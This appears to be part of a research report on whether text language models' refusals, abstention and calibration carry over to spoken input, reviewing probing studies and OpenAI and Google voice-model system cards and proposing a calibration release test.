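A shared refusal direction doesn't imply a shared signal for "I don't know". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in text and found that they differed. Refusals for safety reasons were more like one another than like those caused by a model's limitations. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests.

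No published study appears to have tested whether the same internal signal tracks uncertainty for both typed and spoken questions. Kuan and colleagues note that their comparison of uncertainty methods left out internal signals. Researchers have studied parts of the problem separately. For text, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained probes on 3,000 trivia questions to predict whether an answer was correct and how confident the model would say it was.

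*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* is the closest work on audio. The researchers trained a probe on Qwen2-Audio's internal state just before it began to answer, to predict which unanswerable questions it would answer anyway. The probe had an AUROC of 0.773, while semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, was at chance (0.506). The model either answered all ten times or declined all ten times on 92% of the questions, so repeated sampling showed little uncertainty.

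That estimate is uncertain because only 25 of the 235 questions belonged to the smaller group, and the researchers reported the best of 16 versions of the probe. The questions were also given in writing. Probes on the part of the model's state that held the recording did not yield a useful signal, so the signal seems to arise when the model combines the question with the recording. The probe might therefore also work with a transcript, but the researchers did not test this.

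Other signals in audio models relate to how well the model recognizes speech. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) used probes on Qwen2-Audio to predict the quality of its transcripts, with 70.2% accuracy on one set of recordings and 83.6% on another. The reliability signal that Javadi and colleagues found is in the speech encoder. Typed questions bypass the encoder, so text and speech can't share this signal.

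Some evidence suggests that signals related to truthfulness remain when developers add new kinds of input to a text model. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored each attention head, a small unit that selects information from the input, by how well its activity separated truthful from invented answers. Scores in text models and their multimodal descendants, including Qwen2.5-Omni, correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 on comparable tests. But the researchers tested text and images, not speech.

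Methods for a direct test already exist. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) trains probes in one language to detect whether a question falls within a model's knowledge, then tests them in other languages. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), directions computed from text also steered image generation for most concepts. A researcher could train a probe on typed factual questions and apply it to the same questions asked aloud, checking both the calibration and the ranking of its scores. The researcher could then change the signal the probe detects and check whether the model's hedging changes, which would show whether the model uses that signal.

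A voice assistant could be overconfident even if the internal signal for missing knowledge carries over perfectly from text to speech. If the model mistakes "Brittany" for "Britain", a probe for that signal may correctly indicate that the model can answer the question about Britain. Researchers would therefore need to separate questions the model misrecognized from those it recognized correctly but couldn't answer.

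## What developers test before releasing a voice model

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, because they have the original text model, the speech-trained model and recordings of real users. They often publish some of their results in a system card or model card, a document released with the model that describes it and how they tested it. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o and GPT-Live give figures on unsafe answers, and Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gives figures on ability, but none of the three includes a measure of calibration.

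### GPT-4o and the written tests read aloud

OpenAI already had many written safety tests when it published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024. To reuse them for the model's voice mode, it converted the prompts to audio with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech program, and played them to the model. It scored a transcript of each spoken reply with the classifier it used for written replies. OpenAI reports two scores each for text and audio input, where 1 is perfect.

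| Score | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI concluded that training GPT-4o not to give harmful answers in text had carried over to audio. The second score supports this conclusion because it shows that the model didn't stay safe in speech by refusing more harmless requests.

The share of unsafe answers rose from about 5% to 7%, a relative increase of roughly 40%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the increase is more than chance. It also reports only totals, which can hide changed decisions on individual prompts.

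The released product also had a moderation model that checked transcripts of the user's speech and GPT-4o's and could block a reply. Because it checked only transcripts, it could not detect risks present only in the audio, such as a child's voice.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o in some behaviors that apply only to speech. The model was trained not to identify people by their voices, unless the recording itself names them, but still to name the source of a famous quotation. Between an early version and the released one, the rate of correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and the rate of correct answers rose from 70% to 83%. The released model still refused or failed to correctly answer about one in six requests that it should have answered.

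OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to decline to guess speaker traits that can't be inferred from a voice, such as intelligence, and to hedge on those that might be, such as accent. OpenAI's example of a good hedge is "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." Accuracy across both kinds of question rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

This is the closest the card comes to testing whether the model expresses uncertainty, but it doesn't measure calibration. The model is supposed to hedge about every accent, even obvious ones, so the score doesn't show whether it hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

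### What a synthetic voice leaves out

OpenAI discusses several weaknesses of this method in the card. Some written prompts, such as equations and code, make little sense when read aloud, so OpenAI left them out or rewrote them. If the TTS program garbles a prompt, the tester may blame GPT-4o for the mistake. A transcript of the reply also leaves out any strange noises or changes of voice.

The most serious weakness of testing with clean synthetic voices is that they differ from a person on a phone. OpenAI partly checked this by comparing three of its standard voices with 27 English voices based on speakers from many countries. GPT-4o's accuracy on four tests of knowledge and common sense was marginally but not significantly lower with the varied voices, and its safety behaviour didn't change. But all of this speech was synthetic, generated by Voice Engine, so the check covers differences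 between speakers better than it covers how people talk when they are upset, distracted or unsure what to ask.

During internal testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o's safety weakened when the audio was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes, and when the model was interrupted while speaking. The card has no figures for these effects, so the 0.93 describes clean audio, and the rate could be lower in noisy conditions. A text-based test could not have revealed the problem with interruptions, because a user can't talk over a written reply.

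OpenAI tested GPT-4o's clinical knowledge with 22 written evaluations. On one set of medical exam questions, the model scored 89.4%, compared with 78.2% for the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI noted that further work was needed to test whether the transfer from text to speech it had seen for refusal extended to these evaluations. The remark covers only medical knowledge, but calibration calls for at least as much caution, because the system card reports no calibration results for text or speech.

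### GPT-Live and recordings of real users

By July 2026, OpenAI had two new sets of voice tests, which it used to compare GPT-Live with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. It built the production set by choosing difficult cases from recordings that users had agreed to share and removing personal details. It built the synthetic set by generating prompts from its safety policies and turning them into speech.

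The table shows safety scores for the larger of the two GPT-Live models, with Advanced Voice Mode's score first.

| Category | Production prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
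| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Hate | not reported | 0.87 → 1.00 |
| Gore | not reported | 0.61 → 0.97 |

The largest improvement on production prompts was for those about illicit behaviour, where the share of unsafe answers fell from 26% to 3%. The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, improved even more over its predecessor, with the share falling from 40% to 6%.

The results on emotional reliance show why the two sets can't replace each other. GPT-Live did much better than its predecessor on the synthetic prompts and somewhat worse on the real ones. OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts test clear risks, including some that seldom occur in real use. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer. A model can learn to discourage dependence when a user states it outright, yet still encourage it over a long, friendly conversation.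 OpenAI calls the two sets complementary and warns that a model that scores well on synthetic prompts may not behave well in production.

The drop on real prompts, from 0.88 to 0.82, was not statistically significant, but it may still have been real. A standard test with 500 prompts would normally detect a drop of this size, so this category probably had fewer than 500 prompts, and a small test can miss a real change.

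Several features of the comparison favour GPT-Live or make its scores hard to interpret:

- **The choice of prompts.** OpenAI built the production set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled badly. A new model may have different weak points, and this set would miss many of them.
- **The age of the baseline.** Simon Willison, who had early access to GPT-Live, pointed out in a July 2026 blog post that the previous voice mode used a model from the GPT-4o era. Some of the gain therefore probably reflects two years of general progress.
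- **Missing scores for needless refusals.** OpenAI published these for GPT-4o but not for GPT-Live. Without them, a rise from 0.74 to 0.97 could partly reflect a model that refuses more of everything.
- **The input itself.** OpenAI writes that it transcribes the users' audio, generates a response and evaluates it. This leaves open whether GPT-Live heard the recording or read the transcript. If it read the transcript, the production set tests what people ask by voice, but not how the model responds to sound.

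OpenAI also had people try to break the model without the product's external safeguards. They began with a version that had no safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. Their tests included childlike voices, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but it gives no figures, so readers can't tell how far it has solved the noise problem it described in 2024.

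The GPT-Live card does not compare spoken prompts with typed ones, so it can't show how much of the text models' caution carried over to speech, even for refusal. It also reports no results on factual error, abstention or calibration.

### When another model supplies the answer

GPT-Live's accuracy depends heavily on passing harder questions to GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* gives the figures from OpenAI's charts. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of expert-level science, BrowseComp requires searching the web for hard-to-find facts, and the telecom test simulates customer-support calls.

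| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| BrowseComp | 0.7% | 75.2% |
| Telecom support | about 30% | about 65% |

At its fastest setting, GPT-Live-1 completed only about 37% of the telecom tasks. OpenAI says that setting uses GPT-5.5 Instant in the background, while the high setting uses GPT-5.5 Thinking with more reasoning. The same voice can therefore give much better or worse answers depending on a setting the user may have forgotten about.

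These gains are large, but they don't measure the gap between text and speech. As *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026) points out, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor. A comparison with GPT-5.5 answering the same questions in typed form would be more useful here. If GPT-5.5 scored well above 84.2% on GPQA with the same reasoning effort, the voice system would have lost some accuracy in producing the spoken answer.

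Delegation also makes the safety scores harder to attribute to one model. OpenAI ran those tests with delegation on, as in the product, so a safe answer could come from GPT-Live's training, GPT-5.5's training or both. In a separate review of catastrophic risks, OpenAI assessed the GPT-Live models without delegation and relied on the background model's safeguards for delegated work.

Calibration depends most on whether GPT-Live keeps the caveats in GPT-5.5's answers. Suppose a user asks when a small museum opened. GPT-5.5 finds two sources that disagree and writes, "Probably 1987, but one source gives 1991." GPT-Live might repeat the whole sentence, shorten it to "probably 1987", or say "It opened in 1987." Only the last version removes all the doubt, yet an accuracy test would score all three the same. GPQA scores would not show the loss either, because they depend only on which option the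 system picks.

NVIDIA's researchers trained their voice model to repeat the background answer word for word, which should preserve its caveats. OpenAI says more loosely that GPT-Live brings the result back into the conversation, and gives no figures on how much of the result is kept. A model with a lively conversational style may paraphrase, since a written answer with several qualifications sounds awkward aloud.

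A caveat can also go missing earlier. GPT-Live first has to recognise that it needs help, and then GPT-5.5 has to express doubt. If GPT-Live adds no caveats of its own, then for questions that need one:

share the user hears = share delegated × share GPT-5.5 qualifies × share GPT-Live keeps

With invented values of 90%, 80% and 70%, the user would hear only about half of the needed caveats. The first factor depends on the voice model's own calibration. If GPT-Live is overconfident about the museum's opening date, it won't query GPT-5.5, and the user won't hear any uncertainty the better model would have expressed.

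OpenAI could measure the other two factors from its own records by saving GPT-5.5's written answers alongside transcripts of what GPT-Live told the user. Reviewers would then mark which caveats GPT-Live dropped, weakened or added. Listeners would still have to judge whether the voice undermined the remaining caveats.

### Google's voice models

Google's published results are mostly about ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives scores on three audio benchmarks. Outside companies ran two of them. The table shows results at two levels of reasoning, which Google calls "thinking".

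| Benchmark | High thinking | Minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (reasoning about speech) | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Audio MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 36.1% | 26.8% |
| ComplexFuncBench (tool use for travel bookings) | 90.8% | not reported |

ComplexFuncBench comes closest to a matched test. Google synthesised audio for every prompt in this written benchmark and kept the original scoring method. Running the same model on the written prompts as well would have measured the modality gap for tool use, but the model card reports only the spoken score, which it compares with 71.5% for an earlier Gemini voice model.

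The reasoning setting could also affect calibration. Gemini's accuracy on Big Bench Audio is about 25 points lower with minimal thinking. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar drop for the earlier model, from 90.7% to 69%. If Gemini sounds equally sure at both settings, it is about 25 points more overconfident on these questions at the faster one. Developers who choose that setting to avoid awkward pauses would need to know this, and they can't learn it from accuracy scores alone.

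Audio MultiChallenge tests one behaviour related to honesty, whether a model stays consistent with what it said earlier. But its score combines this with following instructions, remembering context and handling users' corrections, so a model that contradicts itself could get the same score as one that forgets an instruction.

Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live describes safety testing but gives no results. Automated tests and human specialists checked the model against policies on hate speech, dangerous content and other harms. One policy forbids a kind of factual error, medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, but the card doesn't show how often the model breaks it. Google's *Live dialogue* page also says that its audio models went through internal and external safety evaluations, but gives no figures.

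Google has disclosed more about a text-capable model from the same period. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives the change in automated text-safety results since the previous version and reports that unjustified refusals stayed low. Converting this kind of test prompt into speech, as OpenAI did in 2024, would give a first comparison between text and speech.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a model card for translation and transcription models, warns that the transcription models may hallucinate and that the translation model can have trouble identifying the language of speakers with non-native accents. The card gives no rate for either problem. If a developer uses one of the transcription models in a cascade, invented words may reach the text model.

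These cards don't describe Google's newest voice assistant. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card for the Gemini 3.8 audio models, dated September 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced another generation in December. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reports that it succeeds Gemini 3.8 Live.

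### What the disclosures have in common

The table compares what OpenAI and Google published for three voice models. The GPT-Live column includes the launch results and the system card. The table does not cover documents from Amazon, Alibaba, xAI or Anthropic, which also offer voice models. "Not reported" means the developer published no result, though it may have run the test.

| What the test measures | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-Live (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (2026) |
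|---|---|---|---|
| Matched typed and spoken prompts | yes, for safety | not reported | not reported |
| Prompts from real users' audio | not reported | yes, for safety | not reported |
| Unsafe answers | yes | yes | process only, no figures |
| Needless refusals | yes | not reported | not reported |
| Accuracy on factual questions | yes, across voices | yes, with delegation | not reported |
| Abstention | only for questions about the speaker | not reported | not reported |
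| Calibration | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Tool use in speech | not reported | yes | yes |

OpenAI's tests became more realistic between 2024 and 2026 because they now use recordings from real users. But the newer card lacks the typed baseline and the score for needless refusals, so the older card is more informative about whether caution carries over from text to speech.

Google's charts also include competitors' results, such as 92.9% for xAI's Grok Voice Agent and 86.6% for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic on Big Bench Audio. Customers can use the charts to compare how often these models are right, but not how sure each one sounds when it is wrong.

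### A release test for calibration

A developer could measure calibration with the tools it already uses for other release tests. It would need questions that sound natural when spoken, perhaps 1,600 with short, checkable answers and 400 with no answer. The questions should be new, so that they aren't in the model's training data, and hard enough that the model gets a fair number wrong.

The developer would ask every question in four ways:

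| Who answers | How the question arrives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The original or background text model | Typed | The caution that was there to begin with |
| The voice product | Typed | The effect of speech training and of the product's design |
| The voice product | Clean synthetic speech | The effect of switching to audio |
| The voice product | Recordings of people, some with noise | The effect of realistic speech |

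The voice product should have the same standing instructions, reasoning setting and access to other models in each version of the test. If the product doesn't normally accept typed questions, the developer can still enter them internally.

In one run, the system would state how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage. This makes it possible to calculate an expected calibration error for each version. The simplest way to measure the effect of speech is to compare overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy:

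added overconfidence = overconfidence when spoken − overconfidence when typed

For example, with invented results:

| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 78% | 77% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 66% |
| Overconfidence | 4 points | 11 points |

Speech added seven points of overconfidence in this test. If a fifth of the 1,600 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right between the typed and spoken versions, the margin of error would be about two points either way. It would be about three points if the two versions used different questions.

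In a separate run, the system would repeat each spoken question instead of answering it. If most of the new errors involve questions it repeats incorrectly, the developer should improve its speech recognition or train it to ask when a word is unclear. If it repeats them correctly but still gives wrong answers with the same confidence, better speech recognition won't help.

People rarely ask an assistant for a percentage, so a third run should leave out the instruction to give one. One group of people would read the replies and another would hear them, and both would estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Comparing their estimates with the system's accuracy would show whether the voice makes wrong answers more believable than the same words on a screen. For products that delegate to a background model, reviewers would also compare these replies with that model's written answers.

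The 400 unanswerable questions test abstention, and the developer should report how often the system declines them alongside how often it declines the others.

The developer should choose the pass mark before seeing any results. The test should limit both the overconfidence that speech adds and the calibration error in speech itself, because a system that is thirty points overconfident in both text and speech would meet the first limit. The test should also require a minimum AUROC for the spoken answers, because a well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.
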